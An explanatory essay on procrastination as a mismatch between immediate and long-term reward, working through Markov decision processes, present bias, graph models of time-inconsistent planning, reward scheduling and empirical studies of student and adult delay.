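# Procrastination from Misaligned Immediate and Long-Term Reward, and Reward Shaping as a Remedy

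## How a short-sighted chooser comes to put off worthwhile work

Procrastination is voluntarily putting off something one intended to do, despite expecting to be worse off for the delay. *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) cites estimates that 80 to 95 per cent of college students procrastinate, that almost half do so often enough to cause problems, and that 15 to 20 per cent of adults do so chronically.

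One explanation for procrastination is the timing of rewards. Work on a thesis or a tax return is unpleasant today and pays off much later, while the alternatives are pleasant immediately. Someone who attends mainly to the next hour will choose an alternative, and will face the same choice an hour later. Steel points out that unpleasantness alone would lead people to avoid a task altogether, so the timing of the rewards is needed to explain why they postpone it instead.

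Reward shaping is a remedy from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. It adds a reward to each step of a task so that the step's immediate reward reflects its long-term value. Psychologists have since tried it on people by awarding points for items on a to-do list, and developers of language models use related rewards in training. Explaining why it might work and how it can go wrong requires an exact account of how a short-sighted chooser behaves.

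### A model of repeated choice

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a person or a program makes one choice after another. At each step the chooser takes an action a in some state s, moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and receives a reward r(s, a, s′), a single number that may be negative. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still affects what happens next. The model is otherwise flexible. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives examples of actions ranging from setting the voltage of a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

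The model also has a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward counts in full if it comes now, γ times as much if it comes one step later, γ² times as much after two steps, and so on. The chooser's return is the sum of all these:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ can be read as a measure of patience. It can also be read, without assuming any impatience, as the chance that the process continues for another step, with 1 − γ the chance that it stops and the chooser loses all later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T suits a process that lasts on the order of T steps, so 0.9 suits one of about ten.

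A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The long-term value of a state, V*(s), is the average return from that state onward if every choice is the best possible:

V*(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s

Here E stands for the average over chance events. An action has a value too. Q*(s, a) is the average return to a chooser who takes action a now and chooses as well as possible ever after:

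Q*(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

Since the best that anyone can do in a state is to take the best action there, the two quantities fit together in the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of E[r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

The equation breaks an endless sum into today's reward and the discounted value of tomorrow's state. An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action that attains the maximum. A myopic chooser leaves out the second term:

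myopic choice in s = the action a with the highest E[r(s, a, s′)]

Actions can affect later rewards as well as the next one, so myopia does harm when the action with the best immediate reward leads to a worse state, or to no progress towards a better one.

Setting γ to 0 produces the same behaviour. Taking the best immediate reward is correct if the process is certain to stop tonight, because nothing after today can matter. The chooser who procrastinates mistakenly acts as though γ were 0 in a problem where it is well above 0.

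Reward shaping rests on a consequence of the Bellman equation. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, a chooser who knows V* has to look only one step ahead. Because V*(s′) already accounts for the rewards that later steps can bring, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value is the best one over the whole future. Someone else could therefore do the planning, and a short-sighted chooser could act on the result.

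### A report that takes three days

Suppose that a report takes three days of work. The state is the number of days of work done, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each day of work gives a reward of −2, and completing the third adds 12 and ends the problem. On any day the chooser can instead put the work off, which gives a reward of 0.2 (for a pleasant afternoon, say) and leaves the state unchanged.

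The values are easiest to compute backward from the last day of work. With two days done, the last day brings 12 − 2 = 10. With one day done, working gives −2 today and leads to a state worth 10 tomorrow, so its value is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. With nothing done, the value is −2 + 0.9 × 7 = 4.3. These are the values of V* if working is the best action in every state. Checking this means comparing the value of working in each state with the value of delaying one day and then making the best possible choices, which is 0.2 plus 0.9 times the value of the same state.

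| Days done | Reward today if working | Reward today if putting off | Long-term value of working | Long-term value of putting off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.07 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 9.2 |

Working has the higher long-term value in every row, but a myopic chooser compares only today's rewards. When none of the report is done, working gives −2 today and taking the afternoon off gives 0.2, so the chooser takes the afternoon off. The report is in the same state the next morning, so the chooser makes the same choice every day. Collecting 0.2 a day forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, less than half the 4.3 that working is worth.

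The same chooser would immediately finish a report that already had two days of work in it, because on the last day the immediate reward and the long-term value favour the same action. The obstacle is the first two days, when the immediate reward for working is negative and the whole benefit comes later.

Delaying the start by one day loses only 4.3 − 4.07 = 0.23, about a twentieth of what the report is worth. If γ is the chance that the process continues, an idle day brings a one-in-ten risk that the client cancels the report. That risk is an expected loss of 0.43, which the 0.2 for the afternoon reduces to 0.23. Each delay therefore looks harmless, and taken alone it nearly is. But the chooser can incur the same loss again the next day, and the day after. Measured from the first morning, ten days of delay lose about 1.50, and never starting loses 2.3.

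### Delay without procrastination

Putting off work is not always a mistake. If the reward for an afternoon off were more than 0.43 instead of 0.2, the best policy would be never to write the report at all. Hyndman, in work on deadlines, also notes that when effort is more burdensome on some days than others, the best strategy may be to wait for a good moment.

The date of the reward also matters. If the 12 came on a fixed date regardless of when the chooser finished, starting early would bring the effort forward but not the reward, and a chooser with perfect foresight would leave the work to the last three days. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, found this pattern when they simulated students who had a term to complete some required hours. With a discount factor of 0.9 and credit only at the end of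 term, the optimal policy was to work late. When students received credit as soon as they completed the hours, the incentive to delay disappeared.

*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, a 2014 paper, distinguishes procrastination from abandonment, in which people put effort into the early phases of a project and then decide to quit. The two can look alike from outside, since a half-written report may belong to someone who has dropped it or to someone who still means to finish it.

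Steel's definition in the opening sentence rules out most of these cases. It applies only to people who intended to act and who expect the delay to leave them worse off, so it excludes delays planned from the start and useful waiting. Gutterman, Gurung and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Cross-Subject Predictive Validity for Learning Outcomes of Delayed Start Behavior*, a study of 711 seventh-grade students in which those who began their mathematics practice later tended to score slightly lower on tests of both mathematics and English. But they measured delay as the number of minutes between the first student's start and each other student's start. This doesn't show what a student intended or expected, which is a general problem with data on delay.

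Chebolu and Dayan think the definition is too narrow. They would also count a person who sticks to a plan that leaves too little time, and a person who never settles on a time to act and so misses the deadline. Their broader definition seems a fair description of how people use the word, but it includes some delays that are optimal given the person's discounting, so a remedy for mistaken choices would not apply to them.

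Another reason the myopic report writer fits Steel's definition badly is that he gives no weight to tomorrow and so has no use for a plan. The ordinary procrastinator fully intends to start tomorrow. A milder form of short-sightedness describes this procrastinator better.

### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, compared with all later ones. The standard formula, as set out by Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and to Laibson in 1997. If uₜ is the reward at time t, the chooser at that time ranks plans by

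Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ (delta) is ordinary discounting and plays the same role as γ. The factor β (beta) shrinks everything in the future by the same proportion, however far off it is. The chooser has full foresight when β = 1 and is myopic when β = 0. *Procrastination with variable present bias*, a 2016 paper, uses a variant in which the chooser multiplies present costs by a number above 1 and leaves later costs unchanged. A β of 0.85 corresponds to overweighting present costs by about 18 per cent.

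That modest bias is enough to stall the report. With β = 0.85, δ = 0.9 and nothing done, starting today is worth −2 + 0.85 × 6.3, or about 3.36. Starting tomorrow is worth 0.2 + 0.85 × 3.87, or about 3.49. Starting the day after tomorrow is worth 3.31, and never starting is worth 1.73. So the chooser would rather start today than never, but most prefers to start tomorrow. The ranking is the same the next day, so the chooser delays again. Starting tomorrow ranks above starting today for any β below about 0.905.

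This matches the definition in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2002). By that definition, people procrastinate when they think starting now is better than never finishing, expect to finish, and keep planning to start soon instead of now. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish this from not finding the project worth doing.

Whether the chooser ever starts depends on how they expect to behave tomorrow. A chooser whom economists call naive is unaware of the bias and expects to follow today's preferences tomorrow. This person never starts and loses the full 2.3. A sophisticated chooser foresees the bias. If they expect to put the work off tomorrow as well, they must choose between starting today, worth 3.36, and starting in two days, worth 3.31, so they start today. The sophisticated chooser therefore starts tomorrow at the latest and loses at most 0.23. Both choosers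 have the same bias, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from whether they foresee it. Rabin and O'Donoghue likewise conclude in *Doing It Now or Later* that, for activities with immediate costs, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people.

Partial self-knowledge may not help. A chooser whose β is 0.85 may believe that it will be 0.95 from tomorrow on. Someone with a β of 0.95 would start the report at once, so the chooser expects to start tomorrow, takes today off, and ends up putting off the report just as the naive chooser does.

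Whether a present-biased chooser who puts the report off expects to lose by waiting, as Steel's definition requires, depends on when the person is asked. On the day, the person prefers starting tomorrow to starting today, and in that sense does not expect to lose. A week earlier, both starting dates were in the future, so β shrank them equally and the same person would have preferred the earlier one. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the extra weight on the present as an error because it is a short-lived feeling that the person disagrees with at every other moment.

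### Two faults that look alike

The mismatch in the report example also appears in a model of real to-do lists. In *Optimal to-do list gamification*, Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021) give every task a negative reward for the time and effort it takes. Only finishing the goal or slacking off brings a positive reward. They name this misalignment between immediate and long-term reward as a possible cause of procrastination. They also model people as choosing by immediate reward alone, which is a strong assumption because even a heavily present-biased person gives the future some weight.

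In both models, the chooser puts off the work because they ignore future rewards or give them too little weight. A far-sighted chooser who maximised the same rewards would do the work.

A report can also go unfinished because the rewards are faulty. Suppose a manager notices the stalled report and starts rewarding a sub-goal, an intermediate result on the way to the finished report. The writer produces a draft in two days. From then on, the writer can hand in a revised draft on any day for a reward of 1.5, net of effort, but finishing the report still takes one more day of work. Finishing brings 10, as before, while revising forever brings 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15. The optimal policy is now to write a draft and never finish the report, and any reward above 1 for a revision has the same effect. A myopic writer who had a draft would finish and take the 10, but a far-sighted writer would keep revising.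 The far-sighted writer is not procrastinating in Steel's sense, because delaying is the better choice under these rewards.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this danger with chess. A program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. The chapter therefore recommends rewarding only winning and putting advice about how to win elsewhere, such as in the program's initial value estimates.

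Extra rewards for the first two days of work could get the short-sighted writer to start the report, but badly chosen ones could make never finishing more rewarding than finishing. A theorem about reward shaping identifies a form of extra reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

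## Two models in which tomorrow always looks better: the unsent package and the choice between work and play

The present-biased report writer never starts, because tomorrow always looks like a better day to begin. A well-known model of this pattern comes from a smaller task. The economist George Akerlof was living abroad and had to send a box of clothes to his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz. Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, recalled deciding each morning to send it the next morning. According to The New Yorker, this went on for more than eight months, until Akerlof could add the clothes to another friend's shipment to the United States.

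Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, turn the story into arithmetic. The package must go out on one of n days. Sending it costs c, once, and each day without it costs x, so sending it on day t costs c + tx in total. (Time in transit adds the same amount whatever the day.) The total is lowest on day 1. Now suppose that the agent multiplies any effort that falls today by b, a number above 1. This b is 1/β in the notation used earlier. On day t the agent compares two figures:

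sending today seems to cost bc + tx

sending tomorrow seems to cost c + (t + 1)x

The first exceeds the second by (b − 1)c − x, so the agent waits whenever (b − 1)c > x. This condition does not depend on the day t, so an agent who waits on the first day waits every day until the last, when there is no choice left.

With c = 10, b = 1.5, x = 1 and 30 days, (b − 1)c is 5, which is more than x, so each delay seems to save 4 but actually loses 1. The agent sends the package on day 30 at a total cost of 40, against 11 for sending it on day 1. Any b above 1.1 gives the same result, so halving the bias to b = 1.25 would not help. Once the agent is biased enough to wait, the loss depends on how long it can keep waiting.

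Rabin and O'Donoghue explain that Akerlof thought of today's costs as salient, so that they seem larger than they are by the person's own true preferences. He did not describe this as present bias. More urgent tasks coming up each day could explain the delay, but not his forecasts. If he had really been too busy on 200 mornings, he would have had good reason to expect to be busy on the next one, yet he kept expecting to be free.

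### Planning one step at a time

Kleinberg and Oren generalise the package example to any task with a start and a goal. They draw the task as a graph whose nodes are states of progress and whose arrows are steps, each with a cost. At each node, the agent picks the path to the goal that seems to have the lowest total cost, counting the next step in full and all later steps at β times their cost. It takes one step along that path, then plans again from the new node.

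One of their examples has three routes and an agent with β = 0.5:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Seems to cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent starts on route B, which shares its first step with route C, so it can still switch after that step. The rest of B then seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12, and the rest of C seems to cost 2 + 8 = 10. The agent therefore switches to C, which it did not prefer at the start and which has a total cost of 26, the highest of any route.

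In the package example, the agent's total cost was less than four times the lowest cost. The ratio can be far larger if the task gets harder with time. Suppose waiting is free and sending has a cost of 1 at first, which grows by 40 per cent a day. An agent with b = 1.5 sees tomorrow's cost as 1.4/1.5, or about 93 per cent, of today's, so it waits. After 30 days, the cost of sending is about 24,000 times what it was at the start. The agent keeps waiting whenever the growth factor is below b, so the ratio can grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

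Kleinberg and Oren also prove a converse, that any graph with such an exponential ratio must contain a large copy of the package problem, meaning a long chain of states with a separate way to the goal from each. A single step can multiply the true remaining effort by at most b, since the agent would reject anything worse. The remaining effort can therefore become enormous only by passing through many intermediate levels, and at each level the agent could still have finished with less effort. They left open whether the absence of such a chain also limits smaller losses.

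### Starting and not finishing

So far the agent has had to reach the goal, but Kleinberg and Oren also let it quit. They place a reward at the goal and assume that the agent stops when the lowest perceived cost of reaching it exceeds β times the reward. Suppose that β is 0.5, the reward is 7, and the task has two steps with costs of 1 and 4. At the start, the agent perceives a cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and a reward of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so it takes the first step. The second step then has its full cost of 4, which is more than 3.5, so the agent quits. It has incurred a cost of 1 without getting the reward, although finishing would have given it a net gain of 2.

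O'Donoghue and Rabin find that people are most prone to put off the stage that takes the most effort. If that stage comes first, they tend not to start, and if it comes last, they tend to start but not finish. People who can divide the work themselves are likely to choose the worse arrangement, with the harder stage last. Someone with twelve hours of work and a limit of eight hours a day will prefer to do four hours today and leave eight for later, which makes the second stage hard to face.

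A dislike of wasting past effort, known as sunk-cost bias, can make matters much worse for such a person, though one might expect it to help them finish. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) adds this bias to the graph model and shows that an agent unaware of both its present bias and its sunk-cost bias can expend effort exponential in the size of the graph, far more than the reward is worth. An agent that foresees its present bias but not its sunk-cost bias can also expend exponential effort and then give up.

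### Agents who foresee their own bias

All the agents above except the last are naive. Rabin and O'Donoghue compare naive and sophisticated people using an example in which someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the losses from missing them are 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β = 0.5, the naive person prefers a loss of 5 next week (which feels like 2.5) to a loss of 3 now. The person delays again in the second and third weeks for the same reason, then writes the report in the fourth week and misses the best film.

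The sophisticated person reasons backward. In week 3 they would wait, because 13 later feels like 6.5, which is less than 8 now. Waiting in week 2 would therefore leave them facing the 13, and 6.5 is more than 5 now, so they would write the report in week 2. Knowing this, they can safely see the first film, and they write the report one week later than a person without the bias.

Foresight does harm when the pleasant part comes first. Suppose the same person has a coupon for one of the four films, now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The naive person waits until week 3, expecting to see the best film, but then gives in and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person knows they would give in during week 3. This makes waiting in week 2 less attractive, which in turn makes waiting in week 1 less attractive, so they use the coupon in week 1 on the worst film.

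*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) adds foresight to the graph model, where only costs are immediate, and shows that foresight limits the loss there. A sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times that of the lowest-cost path. The proof works backward from the goal. Suppose that the bound holds at every later node. Taking the first step of the lowest-cost path then seems to cost b times that step plus at most b times the rest, which is at most b times the whole. Whatever the agent chooses instead seems to cost no more than this, and its true cost is never higher than it seems. With b = 1.5, the sophisticated agent's cost is at most 1.5 times the minimum, while the naive agent's could be 24,000 times the minimum.

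As with the report, partial self-knowledge may not help. In the 30-day package example, sending today seems to cost an extra 5, so the agent will tolerate a delay of four days but not five. A sophisticated agent works back from day 30 in steps of five days and sends the package on day 5, for a total cost of 15. Now suppose the agent believes its b will be 1.4 from tomorrow on. It predicts that it will later tolerate only three days of delay, so it always expects to send the package within four days. It finds a four-day delay tolerable, so it waits every day and incurs a total cost of 40.

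O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) prove in *Choice and Procrastination* that, for any given task, people who are close enough to sophisticated do not put it off for ever, but that for any amount of naivety, there is some task that the person will put off for ever. They also show that adding a better option can cause procrastination. People choose which task to do by its long-run benefit, but whether they do it today depends on its immediate cost and on what they would lose by a short delay. Someone offered a single retirement investment might sign up at once, but if offered several, the same person may plan to find the best one soon and never invest. For the same reason, people may procrastinate more on important goals, for which they make more ambitious plans.

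### Work and play

An agent can fall into the same pattern without any present bias. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent with two aims, each discounted at a constant rate. Each day it either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the two discounted sums:

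| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.0 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.0 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.0 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work forever. Playing today gains 0.5 and gives up 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow as well would gain 0.25 and give up 0.27, so the agent plans to stop after one day. But when tomorrow comes, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so an agent that replans each day plays forever. It gets 1.0, which is the lowest value in the table by its own reckoning.

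Changing the weights on work and play might fix this example, but Pitis proves that no fixed weights solve the problem in general. He sets four conditions for a method of combining aims. The combined preferences must obey the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Two prospects that are equally good for every aim must be equally good overall. The agent's preferences about tomorrow must stay the same when tomorrow comes. The method must work for any set of aims and give each of them some influence. When aims can have different discount factors, no method based only on the present state meets all four conditions.

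The proof compares two ways of writing the combined value. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first two conditions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Consistency over time implies that it also satisfies a Bellman equation with a single discount factor γ. The first aim's value after one step has weight w₁γ₁ in the sum and w₁γ in the Bellman equation, so γ = γ₁. The same argument for the second aim gives γ = γ₂, so the conditions can all hold only if the two aims have the same discount factor.

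Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9, so another day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27. The agent used these same values when it made the plan, so it goes to work. The method adds one number per aim to the state to keep track of that aim's current weight.

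Pitis points out that this consistency makes the first day's preferences govern all later ones, which is awkward if preferences change or if the decisions pass from one generation to the next. He proposes mixing the inherited weights with current ones, so that early preferences slowly fade. In one calculation the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play. With 90 per cent of the weight on the inherited values, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. That plan is worth 3.105 by the first day's standards, close to the maximum of 3.2. An agent that ignores the past plays for the first five days and gets 2.635.

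### Changing the task

Pitis changes the agent, whereas most remedies in the graph model change the task. The simplest is to remove an option, for example by setting a deadline, which could never help an agent whose preferences were consistent over time. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with three weeks to complete two projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, and her β is 0.5. At the start she plans to do one project in each of the last two weeks. In the second week, doing one now and one later seems to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the end seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week she faces a cost of 9 for a reward that feels like 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, she does one in each of the last two weeks and passes.

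Removing too much of the graph can backfire. In some graphs, the agent reaches the goal only because it can see a route it will never take. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to a child who takes up the violin only because of an unrealistic hope of becoming a soloist, finds the required practice too much, and still gains from learning to play.

A designer can also add routes. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, an engineer, and Alice, his team lead, who wants him to carry out a thorough evaluation. Bob's β is 0.5, so the reward of 36 feels like 18. Left alone, he takes a shortcut that skips the evaluation. If Alice blocks the shortcut, he takes a simpler route that also skips it, because the thorough route seems to cost 20. So she also adds a low-cost link from the first stop on the simpler route to the thorough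 one. Bob still sets out on the simpler route, but at the first stop the thorough route seems to cost 11 and the rest of the simpler one 12, so he switches and does the evaluation.

Alice's solution relies on the same inconsistency that causes procrastination. It does not benefit Bob, because his true cost rises from 22 to 31 while the reward stays the same.

Belova and colleagues prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the graph grows. This is true even for graphs of treewidth 2, which are nearly as simple as trees. They also give an algorithm that is efficient when the graph is close to a tree and its paths to the goal have only a few different total costs. Many real workflows may fit that description, but using the algorithm would still require knowing people's costs for each step.

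Dividing the work into steps can also help. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task that costs three quarters of its reward, and a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the people would do the task as a single step. Half would finish if it were split in two, with a third of the work in the first step, and about 71 per cent would finish with the best split into four steps. Nobody who starts gives up partway. The even spread of β is a convenient assumption, so the percentages are only illustrations.

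### Scheduling rewards

Intermediate rewards are closer to reward shaping, but placing them as cheaply as possible on a general task graph is also NP-hard. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2024) avoids this difficulty by studying a narrower kind of task, in which a naive agent accumulates progress, such as hours of exercise or pages of a thesis. Doing a lot at once takes disproportionately more effort. In the paper's main special case, doubling a day's progress quadruples the effort required.

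In that case, whether to split a fixed reward budget depends on how strong the bias is. If β is at least 0.5, a single payment at the end produces the most progress. If β is below about 0.41, an equal payment in every period is best. For values in between, the best interval between payments grows with β, and an exact algorithm computes the schedule in time proportional to the square of the number of periods. With β = 0.3 and 100 periods, the paper's formula implies that paying every period yields a little over twice the progress of a single payment.

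A β of 0.85 was enough to stall the three-day report, yet in this model it calls for a single payment at the end. This is because the first few minutes of work on any day take almost no effort here, so even a biased agent does some, while the report and the package each require a whole unpleasant step at once. This suggests that frequent rewards matter most where work comes in indivisible steps, or where the bias is severe.

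Those schedules use only rewards that the agent will earn. Akagi and colleagues also consider letting the designer set a goal that the agent will never reach. In their plotted examples, with β between 0.1 and 0.4, such a goal always produced more progress than the best reachable one, and the advantage was greater for more biased agents. The agent works towards the reward but gives up before earning it, so the designer gets the work without giving the reward.

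## Whether immediate reward explains real delay: students, online workers and hospital doctors

Giving too much weight to the present can produce endless delay in a model, but real people might delay for other reasons. If immediate reward is the cause, people who discount the future steeply should put off more work than patient people. Small tasks that offer a quick reward should also draw people away from larger and more valuable ones.

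### Temporal motivation theory

In psychology, the best-known theory linking delay to the timing of rewards is temporal motivation theory, which Piers Steel and Cornelius König proposed in 2006. It combines two older ideas. Expectancy theory holds that people weigh a benefit by how likely they think they are to get it. Hyperbolic discounting means that a benefit loses value quickly over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. A common simplified version of the theory is:

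motivation = (expectancy × value) / (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

Suppose finishing an essay will be worth 30 to a student on the day of the deadline, and an evening out is always worth 10. A student who is certain of success and has an impulsiveness of 0.1 per day starts 20 days before the deadline, when the essay begins to feel worth more than the evening out. If the student's impulsiveness is 0.25 instead, they start 8 days before. If it is 0.1 but they think they have a 50% chance of success, they start 5 days before.

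Steel compared the theory with 691 correlations from earlier research. Impulsiveness, low confidence in one's abilities, unpleasant tasks and distant rewards were strong and consistent predictors of procrastination. Each corresponds to a term in the formula, if unpleasantness counts as lower value.

But impulsiveness in this research is usually a score on a questionnaire, and people who admit to acting on impulse may also be more willing to admit to procrastinating. A stricter test would measure how steeply people discount future rewards and compare that with how long they delay. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, knew of only three earlier studies that had tried to relate discounting to delay. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, in *Procrastination and Impatience*, studied MBA students at the University of Chicago. The more impatient students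 delayed more in two tasks, but both tasks offered extra rewards for finishing early. In a third task without that incentive, impatience and delay were not correlated. The other two studies found no link between discounting and delay.

### Seven hours of work in a term

Zhang and Ma found a better test at New York University, where students in an introductory psychology course had to spend seven hours taking part in research during a 109-day term. The students chose when to do it, sessions were plentiful, and finishing early brought no extra credit. The main analysis covered 84 students. Zhang and Ma measured each student's delay as the average day on which the student completed each half-hour of work, and these averages ranged from day 19 to day 101. Two weeks after the term, the students made 51 choices between a smaller sum of money that day and a larger sum up to 180 days later, knowing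 that one of their choices might determine a real payment.

The students' discount rates varied widely. A 30-day delay reduced a reward's value by about 1 per cent for the most patient student and by 88 per cent for the least patient.

Students who discounted more steeply tended to do the work later, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28. Discounting accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in delay, and a student one standard deviation above average on the discounting scale would do the work about five days later than average. With only 84 students, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.07 to 0.47.

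The correlation between discounting and delay was 0.21 both when Zhang and Ma measured delay by the day a student finished and when they used a questionnaire about academic procrastination. Neither result was statistically significant. Zhang and Ma suggest that tracking the whole course of the work, which gave a correlation of 0.28, is a more sensitive measure. This seems plausible, but 0.21 and 0.28 are well within each other's margins of error, so the data do not show that discounting affects when people work without affecting when they finish.

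The analysis also leaves out some of the students of most interest. Of the 194 who took part, it excludes 21 who did fewer than seven hours and 80 who did more than the course required. Some of the 21 wrote papers instead, but others may have run out of time.

Even a strong correlation would not show that discounting causes delay. Zhang and Ma point out that people who perceive a given period as longer might both think they have plenty of time to work and dislike waiting for money. Choices about money can also reflect a person's circumstances. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show that a person whose rewards grow slowly makes the same choices as one who discounts quickly, so an experimenter who sees only the choices cannot tell them apart.

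The correlation also does not show that the late workers made a mistake. Course credit arguably came at the end of term, in which case a consistent discounter would leave the work until late, as Chebolu and Dayan found in their simulations. The students' own judgements count somewhat against this reading, because those who worked later rated themselves as worse procrastinators, with a correlation of 0.68. However, they gave these ratings after the term, when the effort of the last weeks was fresher in their minds than the free time at the start.

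Willingness to take risks does not seem to explain the delay either. Most students strongly agreed that waiting raised the risk of missing the requirement, but the correlation between their willingness to take risks with money and delay was only 0.03.

Gutterman and colleagues' study of seventh-grade mathematics practice has a similar limit. Late starts in mathematics sessions predicted a slightly larger shortfall in English scores (0.10 standard deviations) than in mathematics scores (0.07), after accounting for earlier scores in both subjects. Missing some mathematics practice is unlikely to lower an English score, so much of the link probably comes from other traits of these students, such as how diligently they work in general.

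### Different causes of the same delay

Chebolu and Dayan used data on 173 students from the same psychology course, leaving out only those who dropped out. They sorted the students into eight groups by their pattern of progress. Some students finished early and some worked steadily. Others worked at the beginning and the end, did most of the work in one burst partway through, or rushed before the deadline. Simulated students with quite different reasons for waiting could reproduce these patterns.

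In one simulation, the student discounts future effort much more steeply than future reward, with weekly discount factors of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for reward. At the start of term, the best plan seems to be to begin in week 2. In week 2, the best plan is to begin in week 4, and the student keeps postponing until the deadline, much as Akerlof did with the package. The student postpones even though the reward comes as soon as the work is finished, but a large enough reward prevents the delay.

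Another simulated student waits for an interesting study to join. If one has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing each week, a student who does not discount the future may still find it worth waiting, while a student with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 takes a dull study now. Steeper discounting here leads to less delay, the opposite of the overall correlation. If a class mixes students like these with students who delay more when they discount more steeply, its average correlation could hide strong effects in opposite directions.

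Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulated patterns with the real ones by eye and did not fit the models to individual students. Their work therefore shows that several explanations are possible, but not how common each one is. The preprint *The Timing of Suboptimality* adds another explanation, that people delay because they do not know how much time they will have. When they know, they come close to the best strategy.

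Experiments could separate some of these causes. Chebolu and Dayan suggest giving the reward immediately on completion, which should remove any delay caused by consistent discounting of a late reward. Making all the tasks equally dull would remove the reason to wait for a better one. If people still delayed, inconsistent discounting would be a more likely cause, and raising the reward should then reduce the delay.

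### Effort that looks smaller tomorrow

In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022) tested whether the discounting of effort explains delay better than the discounting of reward. In their main experiment, 43 adults made hypothetical choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and between a smaller effort soon and a larger one later. The efforts included sit-ups and memorising digits. Participants' estimated discount rates were, on average, higher for effort than for reward.

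This can cause delay even when the reward comes on the same day as the work. Suppose a chore takes an effort of 8 and brings a reward of 10, for a gain of 2. Someone who discounts effort and reward equally will do it today, because the gain would seem slightly smaller tomorrow. But if a day's wait makes the reward feel like 9.5 and the effort like 6.2, doing the chore tomorrow seems to bring a gain of 3.3, so the person waits and faces the same choice the next day.

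The participants then chose whether to do various tasks that day or the next, knowing the reward would come on the day they did the work. They also took home ten administrative forms, such as a passport renewal form, and had 30 days to return them. They believed they would be paid for the experiment only if they returned the forms, and as soon as they finished. People who discounted effort more steeply postponed more in both settings, while how steeply they discounted reward had no significant effect in either. The time taken to return the forms correlated at 0.35 with effort discounting and −0.07 with reward discounting.

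Le Bouc and Pessiglione also compared two models of how people handled the forms. In one, a person picks the best day at the outset and sticks to it. In the other, the person decides again every day, comparing doing the forms today with doing them on any remaining day. The model with daily decisions fitted the data much better. This supports the idea that people postpone repeatedly, although the model's predictions correlated only 0.29 with the actual delays.

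These samples are small, as Le Bouc and Pessiglione acknowledge. The analysis of the forms covers 37 people, because six never returned them, and those six may have been the worst procrastinators.

The experiment's measure of effort discounting also has a problem. In a pilot with eight people, each effort had a fixed date, and participants did not prefer later effort. The main experiment offered deadlines instead, and participants preferred the later ones. But someone with a later deadline can still do the work immediately, so participants may have chosen later deadlines for flexibility, not because later effort felt smaller.

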